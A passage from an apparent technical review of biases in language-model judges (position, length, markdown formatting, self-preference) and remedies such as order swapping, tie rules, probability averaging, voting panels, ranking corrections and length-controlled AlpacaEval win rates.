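Norman and colleagues, by contrast, reported verbosity bias below 0.011 for each of 21 judges and said the problem had become much smaller since 2023. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of +0.44 in Soumik's test but 0.0011 in theirs.

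Soumik compared answers written to contain the same facts, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench answers and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. In ordinary pairs, a longer answer may be more complete or just more repetitive, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of length without a separate measure of quality. It could be low even for a judge that prefers padding if the longer answers happened to contain more mistakes, or high for a judge indifferent to length if the longer answers happened to be better.

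Even so, a correlation of 0.011 is surprisingly low. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the human annotators of MT-Bench chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with the humans on about 80–85% of comparisons that had a human winner. If a judge agrees with the humans 85% of the time, it must choose the longer answer in at least 70 − 15 = 55% of those comparisons, and probably in many more. That should normally produce a clearly positive correlation. The study may have combined the two answer orders inconsistently. If the length difference keeps its sign when the answers swap places but the letter of the verdict changes, the effects of length in the two orders cancel out. Whatever the reason, the figure is not good evidence that current judges ignore length.

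### Formatting

Soumik found that formatting had a stronger effect than length. The test used 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Positive scores in the table indicate a preference for markdown.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
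|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| All topics | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

Without ties, a score of +0.76 would mean the judge chose markdown 88% of the time, and +0.10 would mean 55%. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. Each topic had only ten questions, so small differences between cells mean little, but four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown overall.

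To test whether markdown makes these answers better, two people, one of them Soumik, chose the version they would rather read and use for 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

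This check was small, and the comparison wasn't exact because the people saw finished headings and bullet points, whereas a language model receives the hash signs and asterisks that produce them. Still, the small sample doesn't explain the gap for the Gemini models. Soumik estimates the uncertainty in the human figure at about 13 points either way, and even the upper end, 70%, is far below 97%.

### When should length and formatting count?

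Soumik treats a tie as the right verdict whenever the content is the same. But whether layout should count depends on the grading criteria, and the baseline prompt had no rubric. The judges' weaker preference for markdown in creative writing suggests that they respond partly to how useful the formatting is. That doesn't justify a judge picking markdown in every maths pair when readers are nearly evenly split.

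A judge's preference can be compared with human preferences or with its written criteria, and the two standards can conflict. Soumik's check counts a preference as bias only to the extent that it exceeds that of human readers. By that definition, a judge that chose the longer MT-Bench answer 70% of the time would have no length bias, because people did the same. But if the judge's template includes an instruction to ignore length, as the MT-Bench template does, then under the written criteria a preference for length is an error even when humans share it. Padolsey also advises against using human preference as the only standard, since people have biases of their own.

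The human standard suits a judge meant to predict which answer users will like, but not one meant to determine which answer is more accurate.

### Small edits, tone and citations

Deng and colleagues automatically altered student answers with edits meant to be harmless: synonyms, typing errors, filler words, added hyphens and paraphrases. Paraphrases and hyphens had almost no effect on how well the judge's grades matched the human grades. Filler words and typing errors lowered the match, and synonyms lowered it most. But some synonyms changed the meaning of the answer or broke its grammar, so the judge may have been right to lower those grades. The synonym result is therefore an upper limit on the judge's sensitivity to word choice.

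There is less evidence on tone and citations. Soumik tested only markdown against prose, not formal against casual writing. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* found an order effect with citations, but this doesn't show how much credit a judge gives for citations that add nothing.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

A judge may also favour text from its own model or a related one, a bias called self-preference. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered the evidence inconclusive. Self-preference is hard to separate from quality, because a model's own answers may be better, and rewriting them in another model's style may make them worse. Xu and colleagues cite one proposed explanation, that judges prefer text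 they find more predictable, as their own writing tends to be. If so, a judge could favour its own work without recognising it. Choosing a stronger judge may not help. Soumik reports that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found no strong correlation between a judge's ability and its self-preference.

### Judges that also see images

Some judges grade answers to questions about images. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 of them on 1,804 examples, with scores from 1 to 10. Some of their changes should leave the score alone, such as altering an image's appearance without affecting what it shows. Others should lower it, such as replacing the image with a black rectangle so that the judge can no longer check the answer. If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, the two measures are

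stability = 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

sensitivity = max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

Stability and sensitivity are both averages over the examples. Stability should be high for irrelevant changes, and sensitivity for changes that should alter the grade. If one example's score drops from 9 to 8, its stability is 0.875 and its sensitivity is 0.125.

| Judge | Stability when the image's appearance changes | Sensitivity when the image is blacked out | Sensitivity when both question and image are missing |
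|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (with reasoning) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

GPT-4.1 mini's grades are as stable as Gemini 3 Pro's, but its sensitivity scores suggest that this is because it relies little on the image. It barely lowers its grade when the image is removed. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse when only the question was missing, with a sensitivity of 0.28, but this is more excusable because a judge can sometimes guess the question from the image and the answer.

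## Which methods make a judge less sensitive, and what do they cost?

The simplest precaution against position bias is to choose the order of each pair at random. This needs no extra calls, and over many questions each model comes first about equally often, so the bias no longer favours either model in the win rate. The individual verdicts remain as unreliable as before. Anyone who needs those verdicts, for instance to select training data, has to do more, and most other remedies require at least a second call.

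### Judging every pair in both orders

With balanced order, the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and a program combines the results. If the judge gives scores, the program can average them. Wang and colleagues draw k scores in each order and calculate a calibrated score for each answer R:

CS(R) = [(S₁ + S′₁) + … + (S_k + S′_k)] / 2k

S is the score R receives in first place, and S′ is the score it receives in second place. The answer with the higher average wins. Suppose a judge would give X a 7 and Y a 7.5, but adds a point to whichever comes first. X wins 8 to 7.5 when it is first and loses 7 to 8.5 when it is second. X averages 7.5 and Y averages 8, so Y wins by half a point, the same gap as without the bonus. A constant bonus for first place cancels out exactly, but one that varies with the answer may not.

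Judges that return only a letter leave less to average, and the usual rule is to record a tie when the two verdicts disagree. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, a method for grading student essays by comparing them in pairs, write this rule as a formula. Let c be 1 if essay i wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses, and let c′ be the result for essay j when the order is reversed. Then

final result for i = c if c = 1 − c′, and 0.5 otherwise

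Under this rule, a win in one order and a tie in the other also count as a tie. Mistral 7B, the least stable of the judges tested, was inconsistent on 51.4% of pairs, so the rule discarded those comparisons. A large number of comparisons can make up for the discarded ones. On one of the two essay collections, grades based on Mistral 7B's comparisons agreed better with human grades (a weighted kappa of 0.62) than the grades it gave directly (0.43).

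### When does a tie improve the result?

Swapping the answer order and recording ties helped all five of Soumik's judges on MT-Bench, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, but harmed all five on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. (The paper's text puts the harm at 3 to 13 points, which doesn't match its results table.) In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, so there are no true ties, whereas people called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs a tie.

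That difference is enough to explain the opposite results. Suppose the judge picks a different winner in each order. If one answer really is better, a single call would have been right half the time on average, but a tie is always wrong, so the rule loses half a point per pair. If the answers really are equal, a single call would have been wrong and the tie is right, so it gains a whole point. When a share q of the conflicting pairs are true ties, the average gain per conflicting pair is

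q − (1 − q)/2 = (3q − 1)/2

The rule therefore helps only if more than a third of the conflicting pairs are true ties.

Soumik's counts for Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench fit the formula well. Swapping the answers turned 53 wins into ties. People had also called 26 of these pairs ties, so those verdicts became correct. Another 14 verdicts had been correct and became wrong, and the other 13 were wrong both before and after. With q = 26/53, the formula predicts a net gain of 12.5 correct verdicts, and the actual gain was 12.

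On LLMBar q is zero, so the rule should lower the score by half the share of conflicting pairs. GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points therefore suggests that it gave conflicting verdicts on about 22% of pairs. It had not become worse at judging. Soumik's scoring gives no credit for a tie when one answer is better, and with half credit the loss would disappear on average. Recording ties is useful if a developer can send the doubtful pairs to a person, but not if the developer must choose one of the two answers.

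### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Wang and colleagues built such a system for their 80 comparisons of Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT. Their judge first explains its assessment and then gives its scores, three times in each order, which yields six verdicts per question. The program measures how much these disagree with an entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the six verdicts that are wins, ties or losses. Six identical verdicts give 0, a split of five to one gives 0.45, three to three gives 0.69, and two of each kind gives 1.10. The 20% of questions with the highest values go to human annotators.

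| Method with GPT-4 as the judge | Accuracy | Kappa | Cost for 80 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then explanation | 52.7% | 0.24 | $2.00 |
| Explanation first | 56.5% | 0.29 | $2.00 |
| Explanation first, three samples | 58.7% | 0.30 | $3.19 |
| Explanation first, six samples | 60.9% | 0.33 | $6.38 |
| Explanation first, three samples in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | $6.38 |
| The same, with people judging 20% of the questions | 73.8% | 0.56 | $23.10 |
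| Average human annotator | 71.7% | 0.54 | $30.00 |

Most of the improvement from 52.7% to 62.5% comes from the explanations and repeated samples. Six samples without a swap cost the same and reach 60.9%, so swapping adds only 1.6 points, or about one question. The methods without a swap used random order, and their results are averaged over 100 runs. With ChatGPT as the judge, swapping added 3.1 points to the result of six samples. Both judges improved with swapping, but 80 questions are too few to determine how much balanced order contributes on its own.

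The jump to 73.8% also needs a correction. The 16 human verdicts that replaced the judge's were the annotators' majority decisions and were used as the answer key, so they were right by definition. The total rose from 50 correct answers to 59, so GPT-4 must have been right on 7 of those 16 questions (44%) and on 43 of the other 64 (67%). Selecting by entropy therefore did find harder questions. If Wang and colleagues had picked 16 questions at random, the expected accuracy would have been 70%.

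This still supports using disagreement to decide which cases people should review. It doesn't show that the combined system judges as well as a person, since people supplied a fifth of its answers and the whole answer key. People also account for most of the cost.

### Changing the prompt

In the table above, asking for the explanation before the scores raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 44.4% to 52.6% at no extra cost. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the score can justify it but can't influence it.

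Adding examples of graded comparisons to the prompt can also help. In their 2023 test with near-equal answers, Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% this way. The examples make every call longer and so more expensive, and a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

Soumik compared several prompts on newer judges. With the rubric prompt, the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, then gives a separate verdict. With the step-by-step prompt, it writes an analysis before its verdict. The combined method uses both prompts, runs the comparison with the answers in each order, and records a tie if the two verdicts disagree. Each cell shows the change in agreement with the correct labels, in percentage points, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar.

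| Judge | Swap only | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.3 / +13.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5 / +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 / −6.5 | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 / −11.1 | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 / −7.5 | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |

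The step-by-step prompt is the only method that never lowered agreement. Its two largest gains were both for Claude and may partly reflect fewer ties. With the minimal prompt, Claude called ties on MT-Bench about as often as people did, but its overall agreement was the lowest of the five, so many of its ties must have been on the wrong pairs. The step-by-step prompt removed most of these ties. If it had a similar effect on LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong, some of the 13-point gain there came from making Claude choose an answer.

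Soumik's paper is inconsistent about how many of the MT-Bench gains are statistically significant. Testing 20 combinations of judge and method can produce some improvements by chance, so the paper applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. The abstract lists three gains that survive the correction, while other passages mention two, and the tables contain support for both counts. A regression supports three: the combined method for Claude and for Gemini Flash, and the step-by-step prompt for Claude. McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong, supports the first two but gives the third a p-value of 0.004, just above the threshold of 0.0028. The combined gains for Claude and Gemini Flash are therefore the most reliable of the MT-Bench results.

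Gemini Flash with the combined method reached 71.0% at about $0.001 per comparison, and Claude reached 69.5% at about $0.015. The gap is six questions out of 400, which is within the margin of error. It is therefore safer to say that the cheaper judge did about as well as Claude, for about a fifteenth of the price, than to say it did better, as Soumik does.

Other biases can remain even when agreement improves. Under the combined method, Claude's preference for markdown rose slightly, from +0.68 to +0.73, and all five judges now preferred padded answers, with scores from +0.14 to +0.56. Balancing the order can't reduce these preferences, because an answer keeps its formatting and length when it changes places. The step-by-step prompt alone lowered Claude's markdown preference to +0.49 and Gemini Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60, which is still a strong preference. Soumik recommends converting all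 answers to the same format before judging. This takes almost no extra resources, but it is only appropriate when the criteria give no credit for layout.

### Using the probabilities behind the verdict

Before a judge writes "A" or "B", it assigns each letter a probability, but a program normally keeps only the letter. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also uses the probabilities. In pointwise grading, for example, a judge may give one answer a 7 with 60% probability and an 8 with 40%, and another a 7 with 90% and a 6 with 10%. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 6.9. Across judges and tasks, the mean was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

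Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders also picks a winner in some comparisons that the tie rule discards. Suppose a judge prefers X with 90% probability when X is first and 40% when it is second. The two verdicts conflict, so the tie rule returns a tie. The average probability for X is 65%, so X wins under averaging. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, where a tie counts as half right.

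| Judge | With explanation: letters combined | With explanation: probabilities combined | No explanation: letters combined | No explanation: probabilities combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 88.6% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% | 74.2% | 58.9% | 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 63.9% | 53.8% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 59.6% | 69.7% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

Combining the probabilities can change the outcome only when the verdicts from the two orders conflict, so the gains show that conflicting verdicts still contain information about quality. The judge may have been confident in one order and hesitant in the other. Combining the probabilities never requires more calls than balanced order does.

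The paper also reports that written explanations made severe position bias more common, which seems to contradict the advice to explain first. An explanation can help a judge notice differences in quality, but it also commits the judge to one line of argument. After writing an explanation, GPT-4o was almost certain of its verdict. The average standard deviation of its pairwise verdicts on RewardBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.002 with an explanation and 0.065 without. If the order of the answers changes the argument, the judge can switch from near-certainty in favor of one answer to near-certainty in favor of the other, which leaves little for averaging to recover.

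The benefit of explaining outweighed this loss for the three small judges in the table, but not for GPT-4o. When judges gave scores instead of choosing a winner and the program used the mean, leaving out the explanation was better in 30 of 40 cases. The best prompt therefore depends on how the program reads the verdict. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier and wrote only brief explanations, so these results may not apply to models that reason at length. The method also needs access to the probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Sampling many verdicts is a substitute, but it multiplies the cost.

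### Replacing the judge

Using a stronger judge is the most obvious remedy, but it improves accuracy only in some cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. Moving from the 1.7 to the 4 billion parameter Qwen3 model raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. This gain and the one from the same step on Chatbot Arena data were the only statistically significant results after correction among the 18 upgrades tested, so no MiniMax update made a reliable difference. On PandaLM, a set of general comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model (76.9%) did no better than the smallest (77.9%).

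The flip rate on LLMBar fell from 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 12–15% for the MiniMax models, and the preference for answers padded with harmless fixed text fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. Across the eight judges, more accurate ones flipped less (correlation −0.96). Part of that correlation is automatic, as it was on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7, the newest release in the series, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, so even a better judge needs a swap test.

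### Why more votes add so little

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time. If three votes were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time, and with five votes it would be right 84% of the time. But votes from the same model aren't independent, because each question has features that lead it astray every time. To model this, Yang and colleagues let each question have its own probability of a correct vote and describe how much that probability varies with a correlation ρ. At ρ = 0, every question is equally hard for the judge. At ρ = 1, it always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. Applying their model to the 70% judge gives these figures:

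| Correlation of errors | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.2 | 70.0% | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 70.0% | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| 0.9 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.1% |

On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes of the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. When a judge's votes are so strongly correlated, five cost five times as much as one but add little accuracy. The formula that assumes independent votes missed the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while the formula that accounts for correlation missed by 0.8 and 0.4. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes, so the second formula describes these panels well but was not tested on new ones.

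Their example of a panel that barely improves is less convincing. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A judge that is wrong more often than right shouldn't benefit from voting. If the votes were independent, its accuracy would have dropped to about 44% with three votes and 43% with five. The slight rise may be due to chance or to the different temperatures, which were 0.1 for single votes and 0.7 for panels.

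Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. Models from different companies can still make the same errors, especially if they all receive the same prompt. Before paying for a panel, a developer can have the candidate judges grade a few hundred labelled pairs and check how often they are wrong on the same ones.

### Letting two judges debate

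In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had two judges exchange arguments about LLMBar pairs for up to three rounds. When the smallest Qwen3 model debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final decision. When the two judges came from the same model family or were both strong, it rose by between 0.5 and 5 points.

The large gains are poor evidence that debate works. Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 together ended at 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0% with one call, so a developer would have done just as well by dropping the weaker judge. The program also replaced unreadable verdicts with "A" in the first round and with the judge's previous verdict in later rounds. If a weak model often wrote an unreadable first verdict and a readable second one, accuracy would rise even if neither model had persuaded the other. Yang and colleagues stored neither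 the raw texts nor a record of which verdicts were unreadable, and they acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from persuasion.

### Correcting for order in the ranking

If the aim is to rank models, a statistical correction can replace the second call for each question. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into a ranking, gives each competitor a strength s and derives the probability of a win from the difference. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add the display order:

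logit P(judge k prefers model i to model j) = sᵢ − sⱼ + a × b_k

Here a is +1 if model i's answer comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b_k is judge k's preference for first place. The strengths are also specific to judge k, so each judge gets its own ranking. This is the earlier logistic formula with b_k in place of γ, applied to a set of competing models at once.

Cai and colleagues argue that averaging the win rates from both orders and then fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model is slightly wrong, because the average isn't a logistic function of the difference in strength. Suppose A is one unit stronger than B, B is one unit stronger than C, and the judge strongly prefers whichever answer comes first (b = 2). A then beats B 95% of the time when first and 27% when second, an average of 61%. On the logit scale, that is a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. For A against C, the averaged gap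 is 1.05 instead of 2, but the two smaller gaps add up to only 0.90, so no set of three strengths fits these numbers exactly. The fitted model still ranks the three correctly but gets the distances between them wrong.

The correction can work even if no question is judged in both orders. It is enough for one pair of models to meet in both orders, on different questions, if the other comparisons link all the models together. The correction doesn't work for a leaderboard that compares every candidate with one reference model and always shows the candidate first, because the data would look the same whether the judge favoured the first answer or the reference model was weak. Randomising the order fixes this without requiring more comparisons.

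DIAL then combines the corrected rankings of several judges with a small number of human votes. Its simplest version assumes that people share the judges' common ranking and uses the votes only to estimate how large the differences between models are. For 20 models, this leaves one number to estimate instead of 19. With n human votes, the expected excess error in predicting further votes is roughly 19/(2n) for the human votes alone and 1/(2n) for this version, or 0.012 and 0.0006 for 800 votes. But if people and judges rank the models differently, this version has an additional error that more votes don't reduce. An adaptive version therefore chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each weighting would predict a human vote left out of the data.

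The researchers collected over 410,000 judgements from 21 judges on three benchmarks. They then skewed the data by showing almost all pairs in one order, and added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. Methods that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL remained stable. On Chatbot Arena data, DIAL's rankings agreed well with people's even with few human votes, whereas a ranking from human votes alone could not always be calculated with fewer than 800.

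The model uses a single value, b_k, for each judge's preference for first place. Gemma 3 12B favoured first place on one task and second place on another, so one b_k would not fit either task. The formula also does not allow for ties, and correcting for order does not remove a preference for markdown unless the human votes reveal it.

### How far can statistics go without human labels?

Inferring a judge's error rates from its grades alone would avoid the expense of human votes, but *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that those grades do not always determine which candidate is better. The candidate with more passes is better if the judge only marks answers as right or wrong, makes the same kinds of errors for every candidate and is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. The proof also covers judges that favour their own answers, given at least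 two such judges and four candidates. If the judge uses a scale of three or more grades, even unlimited data may not determine the ranking.

Suppose that candidates A and B receive these grades on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average if the judge is accurate | Average if it raises 40% of true 1s to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 | 1.87 |
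| Candidate B | 35% | 25% | 40% | 2.05 | 1.82 |

B is better if the judge is accurate, but A is better if the judge is lenient towards the worst answers, because more of B's answers really deserved a 1. The grades are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which system is better. Someone has to check a sample of answers or make an assumption about the judge.

Vossler and colleagues make such assumptions explicit in a Bayesian model and vary them to see whether the ranking changes. This takes little effort and is more honest than reporting only the sampling error. The result for right-or-wrong grades also depends on the judge making the same errors for every candidate, a condition that is hard to meet and that a judge that prefers markdown fails.

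### Training the judge

Developers with access to a model's weights can train it to give the same verdict in both orders. They can reward consistent accuracy, meaning a correct verdict in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first answer receives no reward. Rewarding only agreement between the orders would be a mistake, because a judge could get full reward by always declaring a tie.

Cai and colleagues cite two methods from 2026 that reduce position bias through training, *FairJudge* and *Toward Robust LLM-based Judges*. Training a model to evaluate doesn't remove the problem by itself. Prometheus 2, the last judge in the RewardBench table, was trained for evaluation, but with explanations it still gained 10.1 points when the program combined probabilities instead of letters. Each conflicting pair can add at most half a point to the total, so its letters must have conflicted on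 at least 20% of pairs. Soumik notes that trained judges can also do worse on material unlike their training data, so training once doesn't replace testing on each new task. Changing the attention mechanism makes order irrelevant by design, but it requires the same access to the model.

### Auditing a judge

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing language-model judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google recommends that teams first give the judge the same output several times and measure how much the scores vary. They should then compare the judge's verdicts with expert decisions, using a measure that corrects for chance. Finally, they should use several judges, with a separate evaluator for each criterion and at least two different models for the same output.

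The second part is the most valuable, for the same reasons that kappa is more informative than raw agreement. The first part, repeated calls, can't detect position bias. Qwen 3 8B, for example, gave repeatable verdicts that still depended on answer order. Google's guidance mentions that reversing two options can alter a verdict, so a team that follows it should add a swap test to the repeated calls. Using a separate evaluator for each criterion prevents one score from influencing the next, but five criteria then need five calls. Agreement between two models is reassuring only if they tend to make different errors.

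Yang and colleagues propose publishing certain details with any result from a judge, including the number of usable verdicts, the treatment of ties and unreadable replies, the results of a swap test and a padding test, and, for a panel, the correlation of errors. Their debate experiment is a good argument for keeping the raw outputs.

The automated part of an audit is cheap. At Soumik's prices, judging 400 pairs twice in each order would cost about $0.80 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $12 with Claude Sonnet 4. With 400 pairs, a measured flip rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with 8 points for 50 pairs. Human labels cost far more. Annotators in Wang and colleagues' study needed three minutes per comparison, so labeling 400 pairs would take one person 20 hours and cost about $150 at the study's rates.

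An audit applies only to the version of the judge that was tested, and the provider can replace that version without notice. Soumik accessed GPT-4o and the Gemini models through general names, which the providers can redirect to newer versions. Teams can request a dated version where the provider offers one, and repeat the swap test on the same stored pairs whenever the version changes.

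## How do grading errors affect leaderboards and published results?

A leaderboard averages hundreds of verdicts, so some of a judge's errors cancel out and others accumulate. Suppose a judge comparing model X with a reference model picks whichever answer comes first in 40% of pairs, and X wins 55% of the rest. X scores 73% if its answer always comes first (40% + 60% × 55%) and 33% if it always comes second. If its answer comes first in half the pairs, X scores 53%, the average of the two.

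More generally, if position decides a share f of the pairs and the model wins a share w of the others, then

score in balanced order = 50% + (1 − f) × (w − 50%)

Balanced order removes the bias towards one side, but it also pulls the score towards 50%, because each pair decided by answer position adds one win and one loss. X's lead over the reference model shrinks from five points to three. Random order gives the same score on average.

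A smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. On 500 questions with one verdict each, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.25 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The table shows how many questions X's lead needs to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance.

| Judge and procedure | Expected score | Standard error, 500 questions | Questions needed | Judge calls needed |
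|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias, one call per question | 55% | 2.2 points | 396 | 396 |
| Position decides 40%, random order | 53% | 2.2 points | 1,107 | 1,107 |
| Position decides 40%, balanced order | 53% | 1.7 points | 663 | 1,326 |

Balanced order has a lower standard error than random order. When the judge chooses an answer because of its position, the pair always counts as half a win in balanced order, but as either a full win or nothing in random order. Balanced order therefore gives a more precise score on a fixed set of questions. If there are plenty of questions, random order needs fewer calls to reach the same precision.

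The pull towards 50% can also change a ranking if position decides more comparisons for some models than for others. Suppose one model wins 60% of the pairs judged on quality, but position decides half of its comparisons. It scores 55%. A second model that wins only 58% of the pairs judged on quality scores 56.4% if position decides a fifth of its comparisons, and so ranks higher. This could happen if the first model's answers are harder to tell apart from the reference model's.

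Li and colleagues measured how many pairs of models a benchmark can separate, counting a pair only if the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap. Among 20 models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%. MT-Bench's ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. A high correlation over a wide range of models therefore does not guarantee that a benchmark can distinguish two similar ones.

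### What the benchmarks do about order

AlpacaEval randomises the order of the two answers and judges each pair once. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the default judge and the reference model, according to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page. The program scores each pair using the judge's probabilities instead of a single-letter choice, and it counts identical answers as half a win for each side.

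Arena-Hard-Auto has its judge compare each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The 2024 version uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. MT-Bench's standard method scores each answer separately, so there is no order to balance.

According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, the official AlpacaEval leaderboard has not been updated since December 2024 and includes no models from 2025 or 2026. Its developers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but scores from that judge aren't comparable with the published ones. Other software still runs the benchmark with the original judge. EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, for example, uses the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo by default and does not support length control. Two AlpacaEval scores for the same model can therefore come from different judges, or differ in whether they control for length.

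### Length-controlled win rates

Neither order policy helps with a preference for long answers, which is why AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate. To calculate it, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(candidate wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is the difference in general strength between the candidate and the reference model. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the reference model than others. The length term is

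φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ measures how much length affects the candidate's chance of winning. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so the hundredth extra sentence has less effect than the first. To obtain the length-controlled win rate, the program sets the length term to zero for every instruction and averages the probabilities that remain.

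Suppose the model and instruction terms are both zero, φ is 1, and the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.76), or 68%. Without the length term it is 50%.

The correction changed many models' ranks on the March 2024 leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose by 20 places, while several open models with long answers fell by eight. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

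Dubois and colleagues also instructed several models to be either concise or detailed. A metric that ignores length should change little between the two.

| Model | Raw win rate: concise | Raw win rate: detailed | Length-controlled: concise | Length-controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
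| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The gap almost disappeared for Mixtral and fell from 41 to 10 points for GPT-4 Turbo, the result the paper emphasises. It fell only from 15 to 12 points for Claude 2.1 and grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Percentage points make these last two cases look worse than they are, because a win rate near zero cannot fall much further. Claude's gap shrank by about 40% in log-odds. Some of the remaining gap may also reflect a real difference in quality, since an instruction to be brief can make an answer less useful.

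### What length control cannot correct

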